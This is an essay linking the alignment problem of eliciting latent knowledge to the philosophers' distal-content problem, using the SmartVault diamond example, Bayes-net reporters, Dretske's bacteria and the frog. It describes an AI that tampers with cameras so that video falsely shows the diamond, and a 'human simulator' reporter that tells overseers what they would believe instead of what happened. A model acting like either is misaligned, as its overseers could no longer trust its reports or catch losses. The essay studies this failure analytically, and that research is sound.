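# Human simulator or direct translator: the distal-content problem in a reporter trained on human labels

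## Two reporters that fit the same labels

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. A model that learns to predict some part of the world may pick up information that its users don't have, and the problem is how to train it to report that information when asked. The obvious method is to collect people's answers to questions they can answer and train the model to match them. But the model can match those answers either by reporting the facts or by working out what a person would believe. As long as people believe the truth about everything in the training set, both ways of answering give the same answers there.

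Philosophers of mind study a puzzle that looks similar. When someone sees an apple, the resulting mental state is about the apple. But that state depends just as reliably on the pattern of light at the eye, and it is hard to explain why it represents the apple and not the light. Work on the two problems has been mostly separate.

### The vault, the predictor and the reporter

The standard statement of ELK is *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group. It describes the SmartVault, an imaginary building full of sensors and actuators that guards a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to work the actuators, so an AI system operates them.

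The core of that system is a learned predictor, which takes in the video so far and a candidate sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries those actions out. People judge the forecast videos, rating a video good if the diamond is still on its pedestal, and a search procedure goes through many action sequences and picks one whose forecast looks good. The design is attractive because nobody has to follow the actions themselves, many of which are far too complicated to follow.

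A search for plans that produce good-looking video will find plans that keep the diamond safe, but it may also find plans that lose the diamond while the video still shows it. The vault might swap in a fake or tamper with the camera. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a post on the contest it later held for proposed solutions, describes a particularly clear case. A robber puts a screen in front of the camera, quickly enough to do it between two frames, and the screen plays a film of the room with the diamond in it. The footage is then identical to what the camera would have recorded if the diamond were safe.

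The predictor still has to forecast that footage correctly. If it forecasts a diamond on camera because the plan puts a film in front of the lens, the film has to show up somewhere in its latent state, the internal variables from which it computes the forecast. Christiano and colleagues therefore say that the predictor "knows" about the tampering, and they put "knows" in quotation marks.

They propose attaching a second output component, the reporter, which takes in the latent state and a question in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", and outputs an answer. If the reporter were trustworthy, the owner could ask it that question about every candidate plan and reject any that got a "no", without needing to understand how the theft worked.

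The reporter is trained on labels, which are humans' answers to the training questions. Humans can't reliably label scenes they don't understand, so the baseline proposal uses only easy scenes, in which a weak AI operates the actuators and a person who watches the video and reads the list of actions can tell what happened. Some of these scenes include tampering so clumsy that nobody misses it. The hope is that a reporter trained on these scenes will also answer correctly about scenes the labellers couldn't understand. Christiano had described the same plan earlier in 2021, in *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, and noted that many of the optimists among the machine-learning researchers he had talked to expected some version of it to work.

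### Why the report uses Bayes nets

Saying what such a reporter might learn requires assumptions about how the predictor works inside and how the labellers reach their answers. Christiano and colleagues model both as Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows. An arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends on the first, and each variable comes with the probabilities of its values given the values of the variables that point to it. Inference is calculating, from the known values of some variables, how likely each combination of values is for the others.

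A small net with invented numbers shows how a person can reason correctly and still end up wrong. The person's net has three variables: whether a thief took the diamond, whether somebody faked the picture, and what the video shows. Say the person puts the chance of a theft at 1 in 100, and the chance that a thief would manage a flawless fake at 1 in 10,000. The video shows the diamond, with nothing amiss. Either there was no theft (probability 0.99) or there was a theft with a flawless fake (0.01 × 0.0001, or one in a million). The odds against theft are about a million to one, so the person answers that the diamond is there.

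The predictor's net can be much bigger. It might contain a chain from repeated access to a single memory address, which looks harmless in the action list, to corruption of the camera's memory. Given the same video and the same list of actions, it could put nearly all its probability on theft. The person read that list too, so the predictor needs no extra evidence, only a better model of what the evidence means. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drone whose laser scanner streams every data point to a human operator, who still can't work out the shapes of objects from the data.

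Christiano and colleagues model the predictor as a Bayes net because it is easy to analyse, though nobody involved thinks a real neural network is that tidy. They want a training method that works however the predictor reasons, so one possible predictor on which the method fails is enough to reject it. They also doubt that the messiness of a real network would make an honest reporter easier to get, which seems reasonable but has not been shown. The Bayes-net case establishes that the failure can happen, but not how often an actual training run would end in it.

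### What each reporter computes

The direct translator reads the values of the predictor's variables after inference. It computes the value of each variable in the human net from some of the predictor's variables. Suppose the human net has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country", while the predictor has one variable for every point in space, recording what is there. The translator goes through the points, finds the diamond, and sets the human variable to the value that covers that point. It then answers the question using the relevant human variables. In the case of the fast screen, the diamond's coordinates are inside the pack, so the translator answers "No".

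The human simulator uses only three things from the latent state: the first part of the video, the action sequence, and the forecast of the second part. It then runs the human's inference on these, which in the invented example means repeating the million-to-one calculation, and outputs the answer the human would reach. For the fast screen, that answer is "Yes".

The direct translator answers by translating the predictor's representation of the facts into human concepts, while the human simulator answers by working out what a human who saw the observations would believe.

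Christiano had already written the contrast as a pair of formulas in an earlier post, *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*. Let s′ be a situation as the AI's model describes it and s a situation as the human's model describes it. O′(s′) and O(s) are the observations that each would produce, and P is the human's probability distribution over situations. The intended mapping, c, takes each s′ to the human description of that same situation. The simulator replaces c with a detour through the observations:

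c\*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′))

The detour, c\*, generates what the camera would show in s′, then finds the situations in the human's model that would show the same thing, weighted by how likely the human finds them. In the AI's model, let REAL′ be a situation where the diamond is on the pedestal, and FAKE′ one where it is gone and a hacked camera shows the same picture. (The post uses a cat in a room.) The mapping c sends REAL′ to REAL and FAKE′ to FAKE, but c\* sends both to REAL. It must treat them alike because O′(REAL′) and O′(FAKE′) are equal and c\* depends on s′ only through O′(s′).

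To show that the contrast does not depend on vagueness about diamonds and cameras, Christiano and colleagues also write both reporters as short programs for the Game of Life, John Conway's grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The predictor tracks individual cells, but people see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000. From the changing counts they have learned to talk about objects, such as a five-cell object called a D that moves diagonally. The reporters are different programs that take the same latent state and the same question, here whether there is a D at a certain place and time. The translator looks up the cell pattern that makes up a D and adds up the probabilities of all the histories in the latent state that contain the pattern there. The simulator converts each history into block counts, runs the human's inference on the counts, and reports how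 probable a human would find a D.

### Why both get a perfect score

Training works by reducing a loss, a number that measures how far the reporter's answers are from the labels. In its simplest form, with N training scenes, it is the average mismatch:

L(R) = (1/N) × Σ d(R(qᵢ, zᵢ), yᵢ)

Here qᵢ is the question about scene i, zᵢ is the predictor's latent state for that scene, yᵢ is the human's label, and R is the reporter. The mismatch d is 0 if the reporter's answer and the label agree and 1 if they differ.

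In scene i, tᵢ is the true answer and hᵢ is the answer a person reaches from the video and the actions. The label yᵢ is the person's answer, so yᵢ = hᵢ in every scene, easy or hard. In scenes that the labellers fully understand, hᵢ = tᵢ too. The translator outputs tᵢ, provided the predictor has the scene right, and the simulator outputs hᵢ. Every term in the sum is therefore zero for both reporters, so both have zero loss.

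The translator scores perfectly only if the labellers are right, whereas the simulator does so even when they are wrong, because it "exactly reproduces the labeling process", according to the post *ELK Proposal*. Any mistaken label would therefore count in the simulator's favour.

Suppose the question is always whether the diamond is on the pedestal, and the training set has 10,000 scenes, all correctly labelled. After training, the vault has 1,000 scenes where the diamond is gone and no human could detect the tampering.

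| Scenes | What humans believe | Translator's errors | Simulator's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 labelled scenes | The truth, every time | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 scenes with undetectable tampering | "It's there", wrongly, every time | 0 | 1,000 |

Both reporters make zero errors on the 10,000 training examples. On the scenes that the owner built the reporter for, the direct translator is always right and the human simulator is always wrong. Testing on held-back labelled scenes, the usual safeguard in machine learning, wouldn't reveal this difference, because humans understand those scenes too and both reporters would score perfectly.

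Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, adjusts a network's parameters step by step in whatever direction lowers the loss. At a loss of zero there is no such direction, so further training on the labels won't turn a simulator into a translator. Which one training produces depends on other things, such as the network's architecture or any penalty on its internal computation. Christiano and colleagues say only that the outcome isn't obvious. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a popular account, offers a coin flip as one way to picture it. The coin flip fairly represents the owner's ignorance, but nobody has shown that the odds are even.

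This is true of all learning from examples. Any finite set of data fits endlessly many rules, and models often generalise well anyway. Christiano and colleagues agree that most of those rules don't matter. A reporter that answers correctly until 2022 and then outputs "banana" would also have zero loss on earlier data, but they set such cases aside, arguing that ordinary techniques for keeping models simple would deal with them. The human simulator is harder to dismiss because it has no arbitrary switch. It consistently follows the rule that produced the labels, and a predictor that has to forecast human behaviour may already contain most of the computation needed to do this. Christiano's earlier post on the naive strategy made this point, using "intended policy" for honest answering and "instrumental policy" for answering in whatever way gets a low loss.

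Friedl and colleagues turn the argument into a theorem. They replace the human labeller with a general evaluator and the human simulator with an "evaluation simulator", which outputs the evaluator's best guess. They call a training strategy indifferent if it may return any agent that performs optimally on the training distributions. If the evaluator never errs on those distributions but errs on at least one other, an indifferent strategy may return the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. In their example, a model learns from a human engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. Even if every label is right, the model may have learned to predict the engineer's judgement, which differs from the correct answer only on code whose bugs are too subtle for the engineer to catch.

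The proof follows quickly from the definitions. Both agents are optimal in training, so a strategy that accepts any optimal agent has no basis for excluding either. The theorem proves that the bad outcome is possible, not that it is likely, and it doesn't cover a strategy with some reason to prefer one optimal agent over another. It also shows that the problem can arise without a difference in concepts. Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, and both agents are still optimal in training. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) still uses the original terms, explaining ELK through the direct translator and the human simulator.

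### The narrow version of the problem

Christiano and colleagues consider only what they call the narrow version of ELK, in which a proposed method fails only if the model gives a bad answer under three conditions. First, the model must understand the question. It counts as understanding if it could predict what people would say about almost any hypothetical case used to clarify the words. Second, the answer must be unambiguously wrong, and third, the model must know that it is wrong.

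The second condition excludes most puzzles about the meaning of words. A thief who takes the diamond and leaves a fake has clearly removed it. A process that replaces its carbon atoms one at a time over many years is a borderline case, and the narrow version doesn't require a particular answer. The model also doesn't have to teach people new concepts. If the labellers think that miasma causes flu, the model needn't explain viruses to them. But if somebody replaces a chair with an identical one, "nothing has happened to it" is a wrong answer, even if the replacement used physics that no human understands.

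Christiano and colleagues give no formal definition of "knows" and leave the final verdict to human judgement. They consider the case strong when some feature of the model's computation varies reliably with the fact, that correlation is part of the reason the model achieves a low loss, and the same feature is helping the model in the particular scene at issue. Friedl and colleagues define a related idea. An agent is in a position to guess correctly when its observations always single out one value as the most probable, and that value is almost always the true one. A football referee whose linesmen misreport an offside isn't in that position, and the referee's call may be false but still honest. A reporter attached to a mistaken predictor could also give false but honest answers.

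These restrictions make it hard to dismiss the counterexample as a quibble about the word "diamond", but the definition of the direct translator still raises a question about meaning. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues admit that they can't say precisely what the translating functions should do, or even why such functions should exist. Their intuition is that the predictor's variables and the human's variables both correspond to things in reality, and that translation combines the two correspondences. In the Game of Life, a programmer can write the correspondence by hand, but for a trained network, somebody would first have to say what makes an internal variable stand for a diamond rather than the image of one.

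The reporter's answers raise the same difficulty. In *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, Yudkowsky (2016) described a person who teaches an AI the concept of a strawberry by pressing a button whenever one is on a pedestal. Each press ends a causal chain in which the strawberry is there, the person sees it, classifies it and presses the button. A concept learned from the presses could be about any of those links. Christiano and colleagues regard this as essentially their own counterexample, and the vault has a similar chain, from the diamond through the camera's image and the labeller's belief to the label. On the 10,000 training scenes, all the links agree. On the other 1,000, the human simulator outputs "Yes" while the pedestal is empty. That answer is false if it is about the diamond and true if it is about what a person would believe. The labels are consistent with either reading,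 so something else must make the answer about the diamond, if anything does.

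## The distal-content problem in the philosophy of mind

Philosophers have long looked for this "something else" in the case of minds. They often consider simple creatures, such as frogs and bacteria, because the relevant facts about them are few enough to list.

The content of a mental state is what the state is about, and it determines when the state is true. A belief that today is sunny is true if today is sunny. If the belief were about heat instead, it would be false on a cold, sunny day. Misrepresentation occurs when a state's content is false, as when somebody believes it is sunny while it is raining. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), many philosophers think that something must be able to misrepresent to count as a representation.

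The theories at issue try to explain content in terms that don't already assume a mind, such as causes, probabilities and evolutionary history. It would explain nothing to say that a belief is about the sun because the believer has the sun in mind.

### Why causes alone leave no room for error

According to the crude causal theory, a state R represents that an F is present if and only if the presence of an F is always what causes R. Suppose that cats usually cause Joan's belief that there is a cat, but one evening a small fox causes it. Joan has surely made a mistake. But on the crude theory, her state can't mean that a cat is present, because foxes sometimes cause it. Its content has to cover all its causes, so it must be something like "a cat or a small fox is present", which is true when the fox is there. Any other apparent error would widen the content in the same way, so the theory can't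 count the state as false.

Jerry Fodor pressed this objection, and philosophers now treat it as part of the disjunction problem (a disjunction is an "or" statement), though the two aren't quite the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of somebody who hears the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" and thinks of dogs. This person has no false belief, but a causal theory still has to explain why the thought is about dogs rather than the question that caused it.

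Garson remarks in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* that nobody accepts the crude theory. It leaves no room for error because it requires a perfect link between state and cause. Sober, Shapiro and Roche (2018) point out in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning* that if a belief need only be positively correlated with the fact it is about, it can occur without that fact. Such a theory allows error, but it must still specify which of the many conditions that correlate with the belief is its content.

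### Dretske's repair

Fred Dretske began with a relation he called indication. A state R indicates a condition C when C obtains and the probability of C, given R, is one, as long as certain background conditions hold. If a doorbell rings only when somebody presses the button, its ringing indicates that somebody is pressing it. If a short circuit sets it off, the ringing doesn't indicate that anybody is pressing the button. Since C has to obtain for R to indicate it, false indication is impossible, so representation, which can be false, must be something more than indication.

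Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. This allows for error because things can fail to perform their functions. A damaged pineal gland may be unable to secrete melatonin, but secreting it is still the gland's function. Similarly, a state that has the function of indicating C can occur when C is absent, in which case it misrepresents.

"Function" here means selected function, the effect for which natural selection or learning kept a trait. Pineal glands have the function of secreting melatonin because secreting it helped animals' ancestors survive and reproduce, so selection preserved the glands. The function of a computer's trackpad, by contrast, may depend on what a designer intended. Dretske couldn't base all content on functions of that kind, because a designer's intentions also have content and the explanation would be circular.

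### The bacteria and the bar magnet

In his 1986 paper *Misrepresentation*, Dretske tested this proposal on some aquatic bacteria that can't tolerate oxygen. They contain magnetosomes, tiny magnets that line them up with the surrounding magnetic field. The Earth's field lines slope, so a bacterium that swims along them heads for the mud, according to Scientific American's *Magnetic Navigation in Bacteria*. In Dretske's example, swimming towards magnetic north takes the bacteria down to sediment with little oxygen, where they can live.

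If somebody holds a bar magnet near the water, the magnetosomes line up with it, and the bacteria swim up into oxygen-rich water and die. This seems to be an example of what Dretske was looking for, "nature's way of making a mistake". The magnetosomes' function is to indicate where the oxygen-free sediment is, but the sediment isn't in the direction they indicate, so the bacterium's inner state is false.

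But the function can be described another way. Ancestral bacteria survived because their magnetosomes led them to the sediment, and the magnetosomes did this by lining up with the local magnetic field. Both facts help explain why selection kept the magnetosomes, so it is just as reasonable to say that their function is to indicate local magnetic north, the direction of the field where the bacterium is. The bar magnet changes that direction, and the magnetosomes follow the change as they should. On this description, the bacterium's inner state is true, and the bacterium dies because local magnetic north no longer leads to the sediment.

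If the function were to indicate the direction of the Earth's own field, the bar magnet would still cause an error, though about that field and not about oxygen. There is no error only when the content is the direction of the local field, at the bacterium itself.

The bacterium's death does not settle whether its internal state was false, because a true state can also lead to disaster when the world has changed. Dretske concluded that an organism with a single way of detecting something has "no clear and unambiguous capacity for misrepresentation" (quoted in Garson). He also recognized that it isn't obvious how the account would cover meanings that serve no biological need (Feser 2010), but he thought the indeterminacy of function was more serious.

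Real bacteria are more complicated than the ones in the example. *Magnetic Misfits* (2006) describes bacteria in the Northern Hemisphere that seek magnetic south. It also mentions that magnetotactic bacteria in the laboratory react to high oxygen levels by swimming along the field, which suggests that the compass isn't their only source of information. But a second source wouldn't solve Dretske's problem. Suppose the bacteria could also find the sediment by sensing that the light was getting dimmer. Their inner state could then have the function of indicating "local magnetic north or reduced light", and we still wouldn't need to mention oxygen to describe that function. Dretske's eventual answer was that the creature must be able to go on learning new signs of the same thing, so that no fixed list of signs could specify what its inner state has the function of indicating.

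The problem doesn't depend on whether bacteria represent anything, because it also arises for people, as in the example of the apple. People clearly represent distant objects. Otherwise, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, somebody who sees a chair across the room wouldn't try to walk over and sit on it. One could say that bacteria represent nothing, so their states can't be wrong about anything, but Artiga argues in *Strong Liberal Representationalism* that many simple detectors are genuine representations, partly because treating them as such helps to explain behaviour.

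### The frog's three problems

The general form of the problem is a causal chain:

C → P → R

An object C produces a stimulus P at the senses, which produces an inner state R. C is the distal (farther) cause of R, and P is the proximal (nearer) cause. The distal-content problem is to explain why R is about C and not P. Adding selection to a theory of content doesn't remove the problem, because R indicates C by indicating P. If selection favoured creatures in which R indicated C, it also favoured creatures in which R indicated P.

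The standard example is a frog that shoots out its tongue at small, dark, moving things. Light from a passing fly makes a pattern on the frog's retina, the pattern sets off a signal in its visual system, and the signal triggers the tongue strike. Philosophers also use this frog to raise two other problems, and the problems are easy to confuse.

The disjunction problem arises when the frog snaps at a pellet thrown past it. The frog's signal is false if it means "fly" but true if it means "fly or pellet". The fly and the pellet are alternative causes at the same point in the causal chain, and each produces the signal through light and the retina.

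The distal-content problem would arise even if only flies ever set off the signal. The signal could still be about either the fly or the retinal pattern it causes, since both are normally present. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, distinguish this problem from the disjunction problem by how the candidate contents are related. "Fly" logically entails "fly or pellet", whereas a fly causes a retinal pattern, which takes time. A remedy for either problem can leave the other unsolved. Banning "or" from contents would exclude "fly or pellet" but not the retinal pattern, if there is only one such pattern. Requiring contents to concern things outside the body would exclude the retinal pattern but not "fly or pellet".

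Some philosophers doubt that the pellet raises a special difficulty for theories of content. In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga discusses a dragonfly that hunts mosquitoes and notes that no pellets were around while its visual system evolved, so an objector who proposes "mosquito or pellet" could just as well have proposed "mosquito or flying pig". Explaining what is wrong with such artificial properties is a general task for philosophy, and Artiga thinks it unfair to reject a theory of content for not having done it.

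Philosophers also dispute which property of the fly the frog represents. The fly is small and dark, and it is also food. Karen Neander holds that the signal means that something small, dark and moving is there. She argues that selection can't have favoured the frog's visual system for responding to nutritional value as such, because it has never done so. Ruth Millikan holds that the signal means that there is frog food, because food made snapping worthwhile. They would disagree about the pellet, which is small, dark and moving but isn't food. On Neander's view, a frog that snaps at the pellet makes no error, although a brain-damaged frog that snaps at an experimenter's hand does.

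Whatever the outcome of this dispute, the signal is about the thing in front of the frog and not about its retina. Garson makes this point with toad brain cells that respond to worms. Philosophers disagree over whether activity in those cells means "worm", "edible snack" or "small elongated object moving along its longest axis", but they all assume it is about the worm. Artiga calls the choice among properties of one object vertical indeterminacy, and the choice among links in a causal chain horizontal indeterminacy.

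The boundary can be hard to draw. Peter Schulte imagined insects that turn red when they eat potassium, and toads that evolved to hunt the red ones because toads need potassium. The potassium causes the redness, so it lies farther back in the causal chain, but containing potassium is also a property of the same insect. Garson treats this as a dispute about properties, which seems right if the question is only which object the toad represents. Even so, moving content outward from the retina to the world doesn't by itself determine how far out it should go.

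Martínez (2010), in *A Naturalistic Account of Content and an Application to Modal Epistemology*, describes a tension between the two kinds of indeterminacy. A theory that starts from the properties a creature can detect tends to give contents that are too proximal. A theory that starts from the properties useful to the creature gives contents beyond the retina, but they tend to be too specific, such as "Fertile mate that will not die before reproducing".

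### Why the nearer cause correlates better

An example with invented numbers shows why even a careful look at the statistics doesn't pick out the object. Suppose the object is present half the time, so the probability of its presence, Pr(C), is 0.5. The stimulus occurs 95% of the time when the object is present and 5% of the time when it is absent. The inner state occurs 99% of the time when the stimulus occurs and 1% of the time when it doesn't.

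Then:

Pr(P) = 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5

Pr(R) = 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5

The probability of the stimulus, given the inner state, is:

Pr(P | R) = (0.99 × 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.99

For the object, the calculation has to go through the stimulus:

Pr(R | C) = 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.941

Pr(C | R) = (0.941 × 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.941

Over 10,000 occasions, the inner state would occur about 5,000 times. The stimulus would be present on 4,950 of the occasions when the state occurs, and the object on 4,705. If a state were about whatever it tracks most closely, this one would be about the stimulus.

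Other measures of how closely two things go together give the same ranking. The Pearson correlation is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if each occurs exactly when the other does. Mutual information measures how much, on average, learning about one reduces uncertainty about the other.

| Measure | Stimulus P | Object C | Can C ever beat P? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the cause, given R | 0.99 | 0.941 | Yes |
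| Probability of R, given the cause | 0.99 | 0.941 | No |
| Rise in the cause's probability when R occurs | 0.49 | 0.441 | No |
| Pearson correlation with R | 0.98 | 0.882 | No |
| Mutual information with R, in bits | 0.92 | 0.68 | No |

The last column reports general results that Roche and Sober prove under two assumptions. The first is that each cause in the chain raises the probability of everything after it. The second is that the nearer cause screens off the farther one, which means that given whether the stimulus occurred, the presence of the object makes no further difference to the probability of the inner state. The second assumption holds if the object can affect the inner state only through the stimulus. If P stood for the retinal pattern alone, the assumption would fail for a frog that could also smell the fly.

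The inner state correlates more strongly with the stimulus than with the object because, in a chain like this one, the correlation between the two ends is the product of the correlations along the way. Here the correlation is 0.90 between object and stimulus and 0.98 between stimulus and inner state, so between object and inner state it is 0.90 × 0.98 = 0.882. Multiplying 0.98 by a number below 1 can only make it smaller, so sharper senses would narrow the gap but never reverse it. If the stimulus occurred exactly when the object was present, the inner state would correlate equally with both, and there would be no statistical reason to favour either.

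The exception in the table depends on each cause's prior probability. Roche and Sober give an example with a chain of three causes, in which the middle one is the intended content. Given the belief, the middle cause has a probability of 0.676 and the nearest cause 0.632. But the middle cause also had a higher prior probability, 0.252 compared with 0.151 for the nearest. The belief raises the probability of the nearest cause by 0.481 and that of the middle cause by 0.424.

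A theory on which a state means whatever is most probable, given that state, can sometimes place the content on the right link in the causal chain, but it fails on the disjunction problem. Given the signal, "fly or pellet" can't be less probable than "fly", and it is more probable if pellets ever set off the signal. Roche and Sober examined eight basic theories that determine content from probabilities alone, two of which are equivalent, along with 240 combinations of them. Some solve the disjunction problem and some solve the distal-content problem, but none solves both. Their test was lenient, since a theory passed if it gave the right answer on even one set of probabilities, realistic or not.

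They found a measure that passes both tests. It subtracts the square of a condition's initial probability from the square of its probability given the state. They don't recommend it, since there is no evident reason to square the probabilities, and it fails a slightly stricter version of the disjunction problem. Their results rule out the obvious purely probabilistic theories, but not all of them.

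The same trouble affects theories meant for neuroscience. Roche and Sober quote an example from Marc Artiga and Miguel Ángel Sebastián about the fusiform face area, a part of the brain that responds to faces. If a group of cells there represents whatever its activity depends on most strongly, it should represent activity at an earlier stage of visual processing, not faces. Artiga and Sebastián had offered this as plausible, and Roche and Sober proved it for chains that meet their two assumptions.

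Most attempts to show that the state represents the distal object therefore rely on facts other than the probabilities. Neander appeals to the order of means and ends in selection: the frog's visual system came to respond to retinal patterns as a means of responding to prey, not the reverse. Millikan and David Papineau look instead at how the creature uses the state and what must be true for that use to succeed. The frog's response to a retinal pattern feeds it only if prey is there.

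## How far the two problems match

Alignment researchers encountered a distal-content problem of their own years before anyone called it ELK, and mostly described it without drawing on the philosophy of mind. They wanted an AI to pursue something in the world, but could specify it only with sensor readings and human judgements.

### From strawberries to diamonds

The earliest write-up that Christiano and colleagues know of is *Ontological crises in artificial agents' value systems*, which is about how to carry a goal over from one model of the world to another. It proposes bisimulation, which pairs up the states of the two models so that paired states behave alike. Suppose that in state X somebody has tampered with the sensors, so that X looks like state Y to a human. Christiano and colleagues point out that the best-scoring match for X is then Y, because Y behaves exactly as the human's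 model predicts. The correct match would be "a situation where the sensors look like Y". This is the same mistake the human simulator makes, even though bisimulation uses no reporter and no labels.

Yudkowsky's strawberry example adds the labels. Two people train the AI. User1 puts objects in front of its webcam, and User2 watches and presses a button on seeing what looks like a strawberry on the pedestal. Yudkowsky starts the causal chain on the farm:

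strawberry farm → strawberry → User1 puts it on the pedestal → User2 sees it → User2 classifies it → User2 presses the button

The trainers want the AI to learn about the strawberry, but their signal depends on User2's judgement and on User2's hand pressing a button. If the AI later makes a convincing plastic strawberry, User2 will press the button. If it builds a small robot that presses the button, the signal will be the same. An AI that tried either the plastic strawberry or the robot to test whether it counted as a strawberry would get a positive result.

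Yudkowsky also argues that concepts closer to the button should fit the labels better. Suppose User2 slips on a banana peel and accidentally labels a scarf as a strawberry. Nothing about strawberries, farms or User2's opinions about fruit would predict that. To predict it, the AI would have to learn that positive labels are more likely when there is a banana peel on the control-room floor. A concept near the button end of the chain can reflect everything upstream that affects the button, including slips that happen too late for a concept at the strawberry end to reflect. Roche and Sober's result about the frog has the same basis, since every extra link is another chance for something to go wrong.

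A concept can also refer to something too far back in the causal chain. "Objects that come from strawberry farms" also separates the training examples well, but it isn't what the trainers meant.

Christiano and colleagues differ from Yudkowsky mainly in emphasis. They worry more that simulating a human might be simpler than translating, even if every label is right, while Yudkowsky concentrates on mistaken labels and on the AI having a model of its overseer. *Can few shot learning teach AI right from wrong*, a post from 2018, had raised a similar worry about small sets of examples. The true explanation of the examples is that humans picked them, and the trainers have to hope that the AI isn't smart enough to learn that explanation.

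Christiano and colleagues list two related problems that concern goals instead of answers. The problem of environment goals is how to define a reward that depends on the environment and not on the AI's observations of it. The pointers problem concerns things in a person's model of the world that the person cares about but may never observe. The problem is how to identify what those things correspond to in the environment or in another model. For example, someone who leaves money to a hospital in a will wants the hospital to receive it, but won't be there to see whether it does. An honest reporter could help with both problems, because its answers could help define the goal.

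*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue between John and Steve, is one of the few works to connect this research to the philosophers' problem. "Interp" is short for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. John compares philosophers who ask what a bunch of atoms represents with researchers who ask the same about a network's internal activity, and calls these "basically the same problem". But the dialogue's examples, such as a horse detector that responds to a cow at night, illustrate the disjunction problem rather than the distal-content problem, since the cow doesn't lie between a horse and the detector. The dialogue also isn't about reporters trained on human labels, so whether the distal-content problem matches ELK needs a separate argument.

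### The argument, premise by premise

In what follows, the labeller's "belief" is the one formed from the video and the list of actions. The argument that labels leave the reporter ambiguous then has three premises:

1. The label depends on the fact only through what the labeller believes.
2. On every training scene, the belief agrees with the fact.
3. The loss depends only on the labels and the reporter's answers.

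It follows that the loss can't separate a reporter that follows the fact from one that follows the belief.

This conclusion doesn't depend on the premise about where labels come from, since reporters that always give the same answers get the same loss whatever the labels are. That premise explains why more labels of the same kind won't help the translator: when the labeller's belief is wrong, the label matches the belief rather than the fact. If somebody opened the vault afterwards and labelled the scene by what they found, a scene that fooled everyone watching the video could still get a correct label.

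Perfect agreement between belief and fact is an idealisation, which Christiano and colleagues assume in their case against the baseline. For a training set of a billion scenes, they estimate that the tolerable error rate for labellers is around one in a billion. They think this may be achievable, partly because an AI critic could point out ways a labeller might be wrong, and the labellers could then decline to judge the doubtful scenes.

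Dretske's bacterium meets some of these conditions. Its compass depends on where the mud is only through the surrounding magnetic field, much as the label depends on the diamond only through a belief. This dependence is informational, since the mud doesn't cause the field. The frog is a better example of a causal chain, because the fly does cause the pattern on the retina. In the waters where the bacteria evolved, following the field led to the mud often enough for them to survive. A few exceptions wouldn't have mattered much, whereas a single wrong label is enough to make one reporter fit the labels better than the other.

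Natural selection also resembles the loss in that it depends on results, not on what an inner state represents. The mechanism still matters to some extent, because a sense organ that uses a lot of energy is a burden even when it works well. Engineers can similarly add a penalty for computation to the loss, and then the premise that only answers and labels matter is false.

The comparison fails when we look for a counterpart to the label. Training scores the reporter against the label, whereas selection acted on whether the ancestral bacteria survived and reproduced, which depended on oxygen. A bacterium that swam into oxygen-rich water could die even if its compass had followed the local field perfectly. The distal fact, the oxygen level, therefore affected selection directly, while the diamond affects the loss only through somebody's belief. Dretske's problem still arises, because the field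 pointed toward the oxygen-free mud in the past, so both descriptions of the compass's function fit that history.

Buckner's *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* describes a persistent tension in theories like Dretske's, which ground content in an agent's evolutionary or learning history. These theories have trouble assigning determinate content while leaving room for misrepresentation. The vault example shows the problem if we suppose, as a crude simplification, that the human simulator's answers are about whatever they have matched most often. After the 10,000 training scenes, the diamond and the belief are tied, so the content is indeterminate. Adding the 1,000 scenes with undetectable tampering breaks the tie, because the answers have then matched the belief 11,000 times and the diamond 10,000 times. The content is now determinate, but it is the belief, so none of the simulator's answers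 has ever been false.

### Where the belief lies in the causal chain

In a training scene, two chains start from the diamond:

diamond → video → human belief → label

diamond → video → latent state → reporter's answer

The labeller and the predictor also both get the list of actions.

The frog sees the fly only through its retina, so the retinal pattern lies between the fly and the frog's signal. The human belief is on the chain that leads to the label, not the one from the diamond to the reporter's answer, and the label is used only in training. Even the human simulator works out what a person would believe without relying on anyone's actual belief, so it would output the same answer if nobody ever watched the video.

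Roche and Sober proved that the frog's signal correlates better with the retinal pattern than with the fly, on the assumption that the fly affects the signal only through the pattern. The corresponding assumption, that the diamond affects the reporter's answer only through what a person would believe, is false for the direct translator. In all 1,000 tampering scenes a person would believe that the diamond is there, but the translator outputs "No" because the diamond is gone. Over the 11,000 scenes, its answers match the fact every time and the belief only 10,000 times. So the proof gives no reason to expect a reporter's answers to correlate better with human belief than with the fact.

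The video is a closer counterpart to the retinal pattern, because it lies between the diamond and the latent state. But a reporter that only described the video would get some of the easy training scenes wrong. Suppose the footage shows a diamond, but the list of actions makes it obvious that the vault has stolen the diamond and hacked the camera. The label is "No", which the human simulator would predict, but a reporter that described the footage would not. The belief is harder to exclude than the video, and neither the frog nor the bacterium has anything like it.

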